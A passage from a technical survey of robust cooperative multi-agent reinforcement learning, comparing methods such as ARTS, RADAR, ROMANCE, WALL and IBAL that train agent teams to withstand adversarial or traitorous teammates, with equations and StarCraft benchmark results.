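where $I$ is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, a measure of how closely their actions depend on what they have seen. A failed teammate affects the others through their observations, so agents that react less to their histories are harder to mislead. Under certain conditions, the new objective is a lower bound on one that combines ordinary performance with performance under attack. In StarCraft and robot-swarm experiments, MIR3 was more robust than the max-min methods it was compared with and took less time to train. On real robots it beat the best of them by about 14%. The penalty may also have a cost that matters against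 traitors, since an agent that pays less attention to its history has less evidence about which teammate to distrust.

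## Replacing some teammates with a learned adversary

M3DDPG and ROMAX shift teammates' actions slightly, and only inside the critic. Other methods give an adversary full control of some agents during training. The adversary learns its own policy and acts in the episodes themselves, so the defenders reach the states that sabotage leads to and learn from the rewards they get there. This requires a second set of networks and has the same difficulties as RARL, where two sides also learn against each other.

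### When everyone knows who the adversary is

In the simplest case, the adversary always controls the same player, and the others know which one. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, study a one-step version. The team members share one payoff, the adversary receives its negative, and the members can't coordinate their random choices. The most the team can guarantee under these rules is the value of the team-maxmin equilibrium, which is intractable to compute in general, even approximately. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is easier to approximate, but finding one to high precision is still as hard as any problem in CLS, a class of local-search problems with no known fast general method.

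Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, treat tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, IPGMax, works as follows:

1. Each team member takes one gradient step on its own policy, to improve the team's return against the current adversary.
2. The adversary switches to a best response to the team's new policies.
3. After many repetitions of steps 1 and 2, the algorithm selects a team policy that no small change would improve much.
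4. A linear programme computes an adversary policy that forms an approximate equilibrium with the team's policy.

The last step is necessary because a best response is not always an equilibrium policy. In the wind game from the section on RARL, a constant north wind is a best response to a robot that leans each way half the time, but the robot would then do better by always leaning north.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\epsilon$ (where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error) and the sum of the players' action counts. For ten team members with six actions each, that sum is 60 plus the adversary's action count, while the team has about 60 million joint actions.

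The equilibrium can still be bad for the team. In the earlier game, two defenders earn 1 only if they go the same way and the attacker goes the other way. If all three go left, the team earns 0. This is an equilibrium because a defender who switches alone only splits the pair, and the attacker has no reason to move. Yet the defenders could have guaranteed an expected 1/4 by tossing separate coins. The theorem also assumes a finite set of states that every player observes, and a single adversary whose identity is known.

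### Mixed teams with a fixed share of antagonists

Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, drop the assumption that the team knows who is hostile. Their method, ARTS, trains two policies for each of the $N$ positions in the team: a protagonist that pursues the team's reward and an antagonist that tries to minimise it. The designer fixes the antagonist share $R = N_{\text{ant}}/N$ before training. Each episode then runs as follows:

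1. Draw $R \cdot N$ positions at random. Antagonists control these, and protagonists control the rest.
2. Run the episode with this mixed team and store the experience.
3. Move a central critic $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ towards $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mathbf{a}')$, where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the mixed team's next joint action.
4. Update the protagonists that took part to raise $Q$, and the antagonists that took part to lower it.

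The antagonists can see which agents are on their side, but the protagonists can't. Training a separate group of antagonists for every combination would require $\binom{N-1}{RN}$ groups per protagonist, or 35 for a team of eight in which half are antagonists. ARTS needs only $2N$ policies, since each antagonist learns to work with whichever others are drawn. Unlike RARL, it updates both sides at the same time.

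Phan and colleagues tested ARTS in a simulated factory, where agents move along narrow conveyor belts through a 5-by-5 grid of machines. Each agent has 50 steps to complete four jobs and reach the exit. Antagonists do harm mostly by getting in the way. The score is the completion rate, the share of protagonists that finish. Phan and colleagues trained the agents with either QMIX or DQN. With DQN, each agent scores its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. They trained 50 teams for each combination of algorithm, team size (four or eight) and antagonist share (0, 25%, 50% or 75%).

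For the tests, they froze the policies, drew 50 pairs of protagonist and antagonist teams at random from these runs, and played 100 episodes with each pair. Each test used the same antagonist share as those antagonists' training, so antagonists trained at 75% always took three places in a team of four.

Teams trained without antagonists never completed more than half their work when antagonists made up 75% or more of the team in testing. Teams trained with 75% antagonists did much better. With eight agents, DQN teams trained this way completed more than 60% of their work when at least half the team were antagonists.

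Oddly, these DQN teams did poorly when fewer than half of their teammates were hostile. They may have overfitted to the high share of adversaries, but the tests also differ in how many protagonists have to finish. There are two at 75% and six at 25%, where they compete for the same belts. With eight agents, teams trained at 75% also completed less when their partners came from purely cooperative training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to caution, because protagonists can't tell which agents are hostile and so try to avoid all of them.

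The antagonists can also be used to test other teams. Phan and colleagues report a "flaw probability", which is one minus the completion rate, averaged over six kinds of team. With eight agents, DQN antagonists trained at 75% produced the highest flaw probability, 0.71, and agents acting at random produced the lowest. The 0.71 partly reflects the difficulty of the task, because one of the six kinds of team, DQN trained without antagonists, never completed anything with eight agents. Excluding that kind lowers the figure to about 0.65.

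### Varying the share

A fixed share has to be chosen in advance, and the best choice depends on the task. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces RADAR, a method that draws the share $R$ uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each phase of ten episodes. RADAR alternates between the two sides, updating the protagonists after odd-numbered phases and the antagonists after even-numbered ones.

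A changing number of protagonists is a problem for QMIX, whose mixing network has a fixed number of inputs. RADAR instead uses VDN, whose plain sum can have any number of terms. It keeps one sum for each side, because the two sides' returns cancel and a single sum over everyone could simply settle at zero. The protagonists' scores learn to satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in D_{\text{pro}}} Q_i(h_i, a_i) \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\, G,$$

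where $D_{\text{pro}}$ is the set of protagonists in the episode and $G$ is their return. The antagonists' scores add up to the negative of the same quantity. Phan and colleagues include the factor $|D_{\text{pro}}|/N$ to keep episodes with many protagonists from getting too much weight. It seems to do the opposite. In a team of four, if four protagonists earn 8 and two earn 4, the targets become 8 and 2.

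Phan and colleagues tested with attackers they had trained beforehand in separate runs, where attackers made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the team. They also tested with unfamiliar loyal partners, which made up half the team. Every method faced the same ten test cases of each kind throughout its training. Cooperation performance is the average score with the loyal partners, and worst-case performance is the lowest score on any test case. The tasks were the factory with 4 or 16 agents, and a predator-prey task with 4 or 8 predators in which one predator catches the prey while another is nearby.

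RADAR had the best worst-case performance in three of the four settings. In the fourth, predator-prey with four predators, ordinary cooperative algorithms were about as good. Those algorithms cooperated slightly better than RADAR in every setting except the 16-agent factory, where RADAR cooperated best. M3DDPG was last in both worst-case performance and cooperation in every setting, though it was designed for continuous actions and these tasks have discrete ones. RADAR had some advantage because its own fixed-share variants had produced all the test attackers and partners. Worst-case performance was also measured only over a prepared set of test cases.

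That advantage doesn't affect the comparison between shares, since every variant is a form of RADAR. In the factory with four agents, training without antagonists beat a fixed share of one half on average, but with 16 agents the one-half share was clearly better. The random share came first or second in every factory test, so it is a reasonable default when the number of attackers is unknown.

When the threat specification limits the number of attackers, a uniform draw wastes much of the training. RADAR rounds $RN$ up to get the number of antagonists, so with 16 agents, only one phase in 16 has exactly one antagonist, and half the phases have a hostile majority. Taken literally, the rule also produces practically no fully loyal episodes and leaves no protagonists in one phase out of $N$. The paper's compute estimate assumes that fully loyal phases occur, so the code may round differently.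 A designer who expects at most $m$ attackers can draw their number from 0 to $m$, and should make sure that 0 comes up often.

### What the curves show

The ARTS experiments included two variants with one protagonist and $N-1$ antagonists. One of them, QMixMax, trains the antagonists with QMIX, so finding their worst joint action takes little computation. With seven antagonists and six actions each, QMIX compares only 42 individual scores instead of 279,936 joint actions. In both variants, the protagonists improved slightly faster than the others during the first 1,000 episodes. After about 3,000 of the 5,000 episodes they got markedly worse, and they did badly in all the final tests.

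As with RARL, such a drop could mean weaker protagonists or stronger antagonists. RADAR's experiments help distinguish the two by plotting performance on frozen test cases throughout training. The variant with a single protagonist again improved fastest and then slowly declined. The test agents never changed, so the protagonists must have become worse. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the antagonists eventually learning to stall the lone protagonist, which presumably leaves it with few successes to learn from.

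Overfitting is harder to notice, because the training curve can look excellent. In the four-agent factory, QMIX teams trained with no antagonists and teams trained with 75% antagonists both approached full completion during training, but only the second group still performed well when most of the team was hostile. Overfitting can be detected by testing every few phases against a frozen set of attackers from other runs, since the return against them flattens or falls while the training curve stays high. The designer can then keep the policy that scored best against the frozen set. The final score should come from different attackers, because choosing a policy by its score on one set partly fits it to that set.

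Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, try to prevent overfitting by changing the adversary's objective. In their adversary, a "director" chooses the actions it wants the agents to take, and a "generator" alters the agents' observations to induce those actions. The director minimises the team's expected reward while maximising the entropy of its own policy, which rewards it for varying its attacks. Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum. They report that the trained agents withstood varied disturbances in StarCraft II and driving tasks and still performed very well without disturbances. The same entropy bonus could be given to an antagonist that replaces a teammate, but tests with altered observations are only indirect evidence that it would help there.

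### Choosing the worst victim

ARTS and RADAR draw the compromised members at random, whereas a real attacker might go for the most important one. Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, include that choice in the learning target. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, assumes that $K$ of the $N$ agents turn hostile and values the next state as

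$$V(s) = \min_{c}\; \max_{\pi_{-c}}\; \min_{\mathbf{a}_c} \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-c}} \pi_{-c}(\mathbf{a}_{-c} \mid s)\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}_c, \mathbf{a}_{-c}),$$

where $c$ is a set of $K$ victims and $-c$ is everyone else. No attack takes place during training. For each possible $c$, the algorithm solves a linear programme to find the others' best policy, then uses the set with the lowest value. With ten agents and two attackers, each update requires 45 linear programmes. If every agent has four actions, each programme has to cover the eight defenders' 65,536 joint actions.

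Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on a network of two computers, each of which can hold three tasks. A computer can process a task or pass it to the other, for a small penalty, and an overflow carries a penalty of 100. Ordinary Q-learning saved on processing by letting both queues fill almost completely, so one hostile computer could easily cause an overflow. Q-learning's reward fell sharply once attacks affected more than one step in ten. RoM-Q kept the queues short. Its reward was slightly lower than Q-learning's when there was no attack, but the highest of the three methods compared under every kind of attack. The test is very small, with only two possible victims, and larger ones would take a lot of computation because of the number of linear programmes. Mguni and colleagues avoid this enumeration by having their Switcher learn which agent to make fail.

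RoM-Q's formula also assumes that the defenders know who is adversarial, but they won't. The maximum over $\pi_{-c}$ comes after the choice of $c$, so the defenders can choose a different policy for each $c$. The resulting value can be higher than anything a team without that knowledge could guarantee.

### One policy for every possible traitor

A defender trained by ARTS or RADAR uses the same policy whether teammate 2, teammate 3 or neither is the traitor, so training tunes that policy to the average over these cases. Suppose agent 1 can follow teammate 2, follow teammate 3 or work alone. Following a loyal teammate earns 10, following a traitor earns 0, and working alone earns 6. If training always makes exactly one of the two teammates a traitor, chosen at random, following either one earns 5 on average, so agent 1 learns to work alone. It then earns 6 instead of a possible 10 when both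 teammates are loyal, or when the traitor has already revealed itself.

The mix of training episodes determines which compromise agent 1 learns. If both teammates are loyal in a share $w$ of episodes, following one of them earns $5 + 5w$ on average, which beats working alone once $w$ exceeds 20%. At $w = 50\%$, agent 1 learns to follow a teammate and earns 0 whenever it picks the traitor. Under ARTS with any antagonist share above zero, $w$ is always 0, which fits the caution that Phan and colleagues observed. In effect, a designer who sets the antagonist share is estimating how often teammates turn traitor.

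More varied attackers would not remove this compromise, because agent 1 still wouldn't know whom to follow. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* considers an attacker that can corrupt any subset of up to $k$ agents at deployment. It proves that a suitable kind of equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to prepare for every subset at once.

An agent that identified the traitor from its behaviour could follow the other teammate and earn 10. The networks in the ARTS and RADAR experiments are poorly suited to this because they have no recurrent memory and appear to receive only the current observation.

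## Training against many different attackers

RAP trains an agent against several attackers so that it doesn't overfit to one, but does nothing to make them differ. Later methods for teams deliberately vary the attacks. ROMANCE maintains a set of attackers and trains them to behave differently from one another. WALL and IBAL each use one powerful kind of attack and vary its targets at random.

### How ROMANCE builds its attackers

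A ROMANCE attacker chooses only whom to strike and when, and can force a victim's lowest-scored action at most $K$ times per episode. An attacker trained only to do harm tends to use up this budget early, before the moments when a strike would hurt most. Yuan and colleagues therefore penalise it for departing from a reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$, which waits with probability $1-\delta$ and spreads the remaining $\delta$ evenly over the team. The attacker maximises

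$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-r_t - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(v \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward and $v$ gives the attacker's probability of choosing each option. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The optimal attacker then chooses option $x$ with probability

$$v(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{Q(x)/\lambda},$$

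where $Q(x)$ is the return it expects from that option. For example, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a team of five, the reference policy waits with probability 0.9 and strikes each agent with probability 0.02, a ratio of 45 to 1. The attacker becomes as likely to strike a given agent as to wait only when the strike is worth $\lambda \ln 45$, or about $3.8\lambda$, more than waiting.

To make $n$ attackers differ, Yuan and colleagues reward the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their choices,

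$$\frac1n \sum_{j=1}^n D_{\text{KL}}(v_j \,\|\, \bar v),$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $n$ distributions. It is 0 when all the attackers choose alike and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when no two of them ever make the same choice. The average covers only states in which at least one attacker strikes, since attackers wait most of the time and would look alike almost everywhere else. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much this diversity counts against the damage done.

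This measure compares the attackers' choices but not their consequences. On the 3m map, where three identical marines fight three others, an attacker that always strikes marine 1 counts as completely different from one that always strikes marine 2, even though the team faces nearly the same problem in both cases.

### The archive and the training loop

A small population can drift during training, so that the team forgets how to handle attackers it met earlier. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of past attackers, an idea from quality-diversity algorithms, which search for a collection of solutions that are both good and varied. One round, or generation, runs as follows:

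1. Select $n$ attackers from the archive, favouring those that reduce the current team's return the most.
2. Hold the team fixed and update these attackers, using the waiting penalty and the diversity reward.
3. Compare each updated attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ by more than a threshold, add the new one. Otherwise keep one of the two at random. If the archive is over capacity, delete its oldest member.
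4. Hold the attackers fixed and train the team against them with QMIX or a similar algorithm.

The rules in step 3 preserve the variety of attackers better than their strength. A weak new attacker can replace a strong one that resembles it, and a full archive drops its oldest attacker even if that attacker is still dangerous.

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with plain QMIX, training on random attacks, and versions of RARL (one learned attacker) and RAP (a population without a diversity reward) adapted to teams. These are the win rates against ROMANCE-style attackers from separate training runs:

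| | 2s3z | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 8m | MMM | 1c3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 26.7% | 20.7% | 30.9% | 42.7% | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| Random attacks | 48.3% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 43.3% |
| RARL | 56.1% | 86.1% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 41.5% | 35.3% |
| RAP | 64.1% | 84.0% | 65.1% | 84.4% | 74.9% | 45.4% |
| ROMANCE | 81.6% | 89.7% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.5% |

Averaged over the maps, training against one learned attacker scores only slightly better than training against random attacks (58% versus 53%). Training against a population of attackers (RAP) reaches 70%, and ROMANCE reaches 83%. ROMANCE's lead over RAP mostly disappears when the attackers don't come from its own generator. Under random attacks, the two methods differed significantly on only one of the six maps.

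In the MMM battles that Yuan and colleagues illustrate, the trained team changes its tactics in response to attacks. When an attack drags one unit away, the others retreat and wait for it instead of charging. When an attack stops the medical unit from healing, healthy units move forward to cover the injured ones.

The ablations support both the penalty and the diversity reward. On 3m, the full method produced the most damaging attackers. Attackers trained without the waiting penalty did less damage, and those from a plain population did even less. On 3s_vs_3z, teams did noticeably worse when $\alpha$ was 0 or 0.01, while values from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results. The version with $\alpha = 0$ still had the archive and its similarity threshold, so the archive alone didn't provide enough variety there. None of these ablations removes only the archive, so its own contribution is unclear.

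### Wolfpack: striking the rescuers

ROMANCE's attackers strike one agent at a time, leaving the rest of the team free to help the victim. The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* strikes those helpers next, using the value network to predict who would respond before anyone has moved. After forcing a harmful action on a random agent, it calculates how far this lowers $Q_{tot}$, the team's estimated value. It then computes one gradient step on the other agents' action scores that would reduce this loss, and converts each agent's scores before and after that step into probabilities. The $m$ agents whose probabilities change most become the targets for the next three time steps.

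Each attacked agent takes the action that lowers $Q_{tot}$ most. Under QMIX, this is the same action that ROMANCE would force, because $Q_{tot}$ never rises when an agent's own score falls. The two attacks therefore differ only in which agents they target and when.

For timing, a transformer network trained on stored episodes predicts the coming states, and from these the attack estimates $\Delta_l$, the total loss in value if the pack strikes at step $l$. At step $t$ it strikes with probability

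$$P_t = \frac{e^{\Delta_t/T}}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} e^{\Delta_l/T}}.$$

If all 20 steps look equally damaging, the probability of striking now is 5%. With the default temperature $T = 0.5$, it rises to 28% if striking now would do 1 unit more damage to the team than striking at any other step.

WALL trains a team against this attack with an ordinary value-based algorithm. The table gives average win rates over the same six maps.

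| Trained with | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Random attacks | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Training against ROMANCE's varied attackers prepared the team for the Wolfpack attack no better than training against random actions did. ROMANCE's attackers all belonged to one family, and none of them made coordinated strikes. WALL, which trains against the Wolfpack attack, won at least 83.6% of its battles on every map under that attack, and it also did better than ROMANCE against ROMANCE's attackers.

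The comparison is not entirely even, because the budget counts steps and a Wolfpack strike can hit several agents in one step. On MMM, where $m = 4$, the test allowed eight attack steps. Two packs can therefore force up to $2 \times (1 + 3 \times 4) = 26$ actions, while a ROMANCE attacker forces 8. On 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where $m = 1$, both attacks force the same number of actions, and pursuing the helpers is not always more damaging. Plain QMIX won 31.0% of games under Wolfpack and 66.5% under ROMANCE's attackers on 3m, but 84.4% and 72.4%, respectively, on 3s_vs_3z.

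WALL's training was also harsher, allowing 16 attack steps on MMM, or up to 52 forced actions per episode, whereas the published ROMANCE setting for that map is 8 attack steps. The number of attacks isn't the only factor, though, because choosing the follow-up targets and the timing at random produced less robust teams in ablations on 8m and MMM.

Some randomness in the attacks still helped. Starting with a random victim generally produced more robust teams than always starting with the most damaging one. Very low temperatures, which concentrate strikes on a few predictable moments, also made teams less robust. On 8m, teams trained best with three follow-up targets, while four made the task too hard to learn.

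### IBAL: cutting the team in two

IBAL, introduced in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacks the interactions between agents instead of the team's estimated value. At the start of each episode, it splits the team at random into two groups. The attacker tries to reduce the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much each group's behaviour reveals about the other's. For example, if two agents each choose A or B with equal probability, their choices share one bit of mutual information when they always match and none when they are independent.

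The influence of group 2 on group 1 has two parts:

$$I(\mathbf{o}_1', \mathbf{a}_1; \mathbf{a}_2 \mid \mathbf{h}) = I(\mathbf{o}_1'; \mathbf{a}_2 \mid \mathbf{a}_1, \mathbf{h}) + I(\mathbf{a}_1; \mathbf{a}_2 \mid \mathbf{h}).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ are the groups' actions, $\mathbf{o}_1'$ is what group 1 observes next, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the team's history. The first term on the right measures how much group 2's actions affect what group 1 sees, and the second measures how closely the two groups' actions are correlated.

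The attacker reduces the first term by zeroing the entries of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group. In a test with one agent separated from seven others, these were the entries that described the seven, so a designer who knows the observation layout could blank out the same entries by hand.

To reduce the second term, the attacker sometimes replaces the actions of the smaller group with those that a prediction network rates as least informative about the other group. The formula fits this step less well, because agents that choose separately have independent actions once $\mathbf{h}$ includes everyone's full history, so the exact second term would be zero. The attacker minimises a network's estimate of the term, which can be positive when the network predicts one group's actions from the other's instead of from the history.

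In practice, the attacked units retreat. A marine leaves the front line, and a medical unit moves away from the soldiers it should heal. This is a good model of desertion but a poor one of a traitor that manipulates its teammates. A unit that draws others into an ambush influences them heavily, so an attacker that minimises influence would avoid that tactic.

IBAL draws the size of the smaller group uniformly from 0 to a maximum of $g$. At $g = 4$, a fifth of the episodes have no attack, and a team of eight can face 162 different splits. IBAL does this without storing a population. The attacker replaces actions with a probability of at least $1/g$, and the upper limit on this probability grows by 10% whenever the team's success rate is at least 80%.

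The same group at UNIST, a South Korean university, developed WALL and IBAL. In the IBAL experiments, these were the average win rates over the six maps:

| Attack in the test | Plain QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMANCE's attackers | 68% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Wolfpack | 40% | 64% | 92% | 86% |
| Interaction-breaking | 6% | 14% | 14% | 86% |

WALL, which had looked robust to everything, fails against the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL does well against all three attacks, although WALL stays ahead under Wolfpack. Outside these maps, IBAL raised the win rate under the interaction-breaking attack from 4.7% to 95.0% on 8m with MAPPO as the learning algorithm, and raised success in Level-Based Foraging with ten agents from 56% to 95%.

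The largest differences outside IBAL's own attack came when one allied unit, chosen at random, was missing:

| | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 2s3z | 8m | 1c3s5z | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 13.3% | 80.8% | 51.0% |
| ROMANCE | 0% | 55.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% | 86.5% | 71.9% |
| WALL | 0% | 37.5% | 7.3% | 25.4% | 80.2% | 77.1% |
| IBAL | 25.0% | 93.5% | 81.7% | 87.0% | 99.0% | 92.7% |

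With two units missing, IBAL won 71.0% of games on 1c3s5z, compared with 50.0% for WALL, and 58.1% on MMM, compared with 27.1% for WALL. No method won on the other four maps.

Much of this lead may come from how long the attacks last. On 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, $g$ is 1, so the minimum probability of replacing an action is also 1. In half of its training episodes on those maps, IBAL faced a unit that stayed under hostile control for the whole battle. Such a unit is close to a missing one, and it is more like a fixed Byzantine traitor than the brief interference in ROMANCE or WALL is. The experiments include no team trained with crashed units, an obvious alternative that takes less computation, so it is unclear whether the mutual-information calculation is necessary for these gains. Each part of the attack did contribute on 8m, where removing either the masking or the changed actions substantially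 lowered the win rate with one unit missing. Masking random entries also did worse than masking the informative ones.

### A case where one exploiter was enough

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) compared ways of supplying the adversary while keeping the defenders' network the same. At each of 100 steps, six agents each claim or yield one unit of a resource. A lone claimer gets all of it, while two or more claimers split $1-c$ equally and the rest is lost. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far. The adversary is a free-rider that tries to get as much of the resource as it can, and the defenders aren't told how many free-riders there are.

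Savcı measures exploitation by

$$\rho = \frac{\text{free-riders' share of everything delivered}}{\text{free-riders' share of the team}}.$$

A lone free-rider among six scores 1 if it collects a sixth of the total, 1.2 if it collects a fifth, and 6 if it takes everything. The measure does not account for waste. If all six agents always claim, $\rho$ is 1, but at $c = 0.9$ only a tenth of the resource reaches anyone. The measure would also be misleading for sabotage, since an agent that destroys the supply and keeps nothing for itself scores 0.

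Savcı compared three ways of training defenders: against one exploiter that learned alongside them, against a population of four such exploiters, and in a league. In the league, the defenders train against all the exploiters from earlier rounds, and each round adds a new one trained against the current defenders. Savcı then tested each finished team against a fresh exploiter. At $c = 0.3$, all three methods averaged a $\rho$ of about 1.48. At $c = 0.5$, they ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, with overlapping confidence intervals. Training against a fixed script that always claims was clearly worse, at 1.90 and 2.03.

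The league's six rounds took 13,200 updates, compared with 3,000 for the population. Savcı still prefers the league, because results with a single exploiter varied more between runs at low $c$. With five runs per method and only two values of $c$, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from variety.

Training against every earlier exploiter in the league also did not prepare the team for a simple attacker that punishment could not deter. League-trained defenders punish claiming, so the learned exploiters hid until the last quarter of the episode. A script that claims at every step, regardless of punishment, scored 1.72 against the league-trained team at $c = 0.5$ and 3.93 at $c = 0.9$, while the learned exploiters averaged 1.36 and 1.20.

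### When variety is worth the cost

The results in Savcı's game and in StarCraft are compatible. An exploiter with two actions can vary little besides the timing of its claims, so a single exploiter that keeps learning may cover most of the possibilities. A StarCraft attacker can also choose among victims with different roles. In Yuan and colleagues' results, RARL nearly matches ROMANCE on 3m, which has three identical marines, but wins half as often on MMM, which has ten units of three types. The pattern isn't consistent, since ROMANCE also has a large lead on 3s_vs_3z, where all three allied units are the same.

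A small version of Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test can show whether training against a population of attackers is likely to help. Two or three teams each train against a single attacker, then play against one another's attackers. If their win rates fall sharply, a population is worth trying, but if the rates stay about the same, more attackers of that kind will probably add little.

Adding a different kind of attack seems a better use of compute than adding more attackers of the same kind. ROMANCE's population did not prepare teams for Wolfpack, and WALL did not prepare them for a unit that deserts. A reasonable mixture would include brief strikes on one agent, coordinated strikes, a member that stays hostile throughout, and a few fixed scripts, but nothing the threat specification excludes. These experiments trained each team against one family of attacks at a time, so how well such a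 mixture works is unknown.

About three learned attackers is a sensible starting number, in line with Vinitsky and colleagues' results on Hopper. If each attacker needs as much training as the team, one attacker doubles the total training and four multiply it by five.

Choosing attackers only by the damage they do tends to fill the population with near copies. Selecting some by damage and drawing the rest evenly from the archive is safer. Archived attackers need no further training, but their damage scores go out of date as the team improves. Rescoring 50 attackers over 32 episodes each takes 1,600 episodes, so it makes sense to rescore them only every few generations.

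WALL and IBAL avoid training a population of attackers, though they need extra prediction networks. Experiments with both ran on a machine with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and IBAL took only slightly longer to train than plain QMIX. A designer who wants to try ROMANCE without building a population can start from the code released by Yuan and colleagues, which includes trained attackers and teams for 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z, although they warn that the code is hard to read.

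## Inferring which teammate is compromised and adapting to it

The methods described so far make teams harder to exploit, but most do not try to estimate which member is the traitor. An agent that remembers its teammates' actions could do better, because it could work closely with those that act loyally and stop relying on the one that doesn't. Li and colleagues built EIR-MAPPO on this idea. They treat each member's loyalty as a hidden fact that the others estimate during the episode, which makes the task a Bayesian game.

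### Types and beliefs

John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games in 1967 for situations in which players lack information about one another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines such a game by the tuple

$$(\mathcal{N}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \{\Theta_i\}, p, \{u_i\}).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of players, $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of player $i$'s actions, and $\Theta_i$ is the set of its possible types. The common prior $p$ gives the probability of each combination of types, and the payoff $u_i$ depends on everyone's actions and types. The types are drawn from $p$ before play begins, and each player sees only its own type. A player that is unsure which game it is in can therefore treat the situation as one known game with a hidden starting state, and reason about that state with ordinary probability.

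When a game has several steps, players update their beliefs about one another using Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior probability that a teammate is a traitor is 0.2, a loyal teammate wastes 10% of its moves, and a traitor wastes 50%. The odds that the teammate is a traitor start at 1 to 4. Each wasted move multiplies them by 5, and each useful move multiplies them by 5/9. One wasted move raises the probability to 56%, and a second in a row raises it to 86%.

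### Strangers with good intentions

Researchers had already used Bayesian games for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate straight away with partners it has never met. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the usual assumptions: the agent can't coordinate with its partners beforehand, it doesn't control them, and they are trying to collaborate.

*Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a common approach in which the designer groups possible partners into types and trains a best response to each. Once deployed, the agent infers a new partner's most likely type from the partner's behaviour and plays the matching response. *RecBayes* (2025) takes a similar approach for agents that see only part of the state. It is tested in Level-Based Foraging and predator-prey,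 where an agent has to work out which team it has joined, which task the team is doing, or both.

Choosing the response that worked best on average in the past can go wrong even with loyal partners. Xing and colleagues imagine a pet boarder who tries two routines on 1,000 cats each. The first pleases 600 owners and the second only 500, yet the second is better for both kittens and adult cats. This can happen if adult cats are easier to please and the boarder mostly used the first routine on them. For example, the first routine might have worked for 560 of 800 adults and 40 of 200 kittens, and the second for 240 of 300 adults and 260 of 700 kittens. The label "compromised" carries a similar risk because it covers both a member that freezes and one that lures its teammates into an ambush. The response that looks best on average over past episodes could be wrong for both.

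A traitor also violates the assumption of goodwill in ad hoc teamwork. Partners there may have additional goals of their own, but *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes that these never conflict with the shared goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) argues that an agent working among people shouldn't assume everyone it meets is a potential collaborator. Unlike a clumsy partner, a traitor also has a reason to hide its type.

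### Ex ante and ex interim robustness

Li and colleagues put a prior $p(\theta)$ on the team's type vector and define two kinds of robust equilibrium. In an ex ante equilibrium, the agents choose policies using only the prior:

$$\pi^{EA} \in \arg\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid H)} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi(\cdot \mid H, \theta)} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the agents' history and $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the type vector is $\theta$. In an ex interim equilibrium, agent $i$'s belief $b^i = p(\theta \mid H^i)$ replaces the prior:

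$$\pi^{EI} \in \arg\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid H, b)} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi(\cdot \mid H, \theta)} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

The ex interim definition also requires that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that each policy maximise expected value under the current belief at every history.

Li and colleagues classify earlier methods such as ARTS and RADAR as ex ante. The label fits agents with no memory, but it understates what planning from a prior can do. A plan chosen before the episode can specify what to do after suspicious behaviour, and the best such plan already responds to evidence as Bayes' rule would. The practical difference is whether agents use what they have seen.

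### A game of joint and solo work

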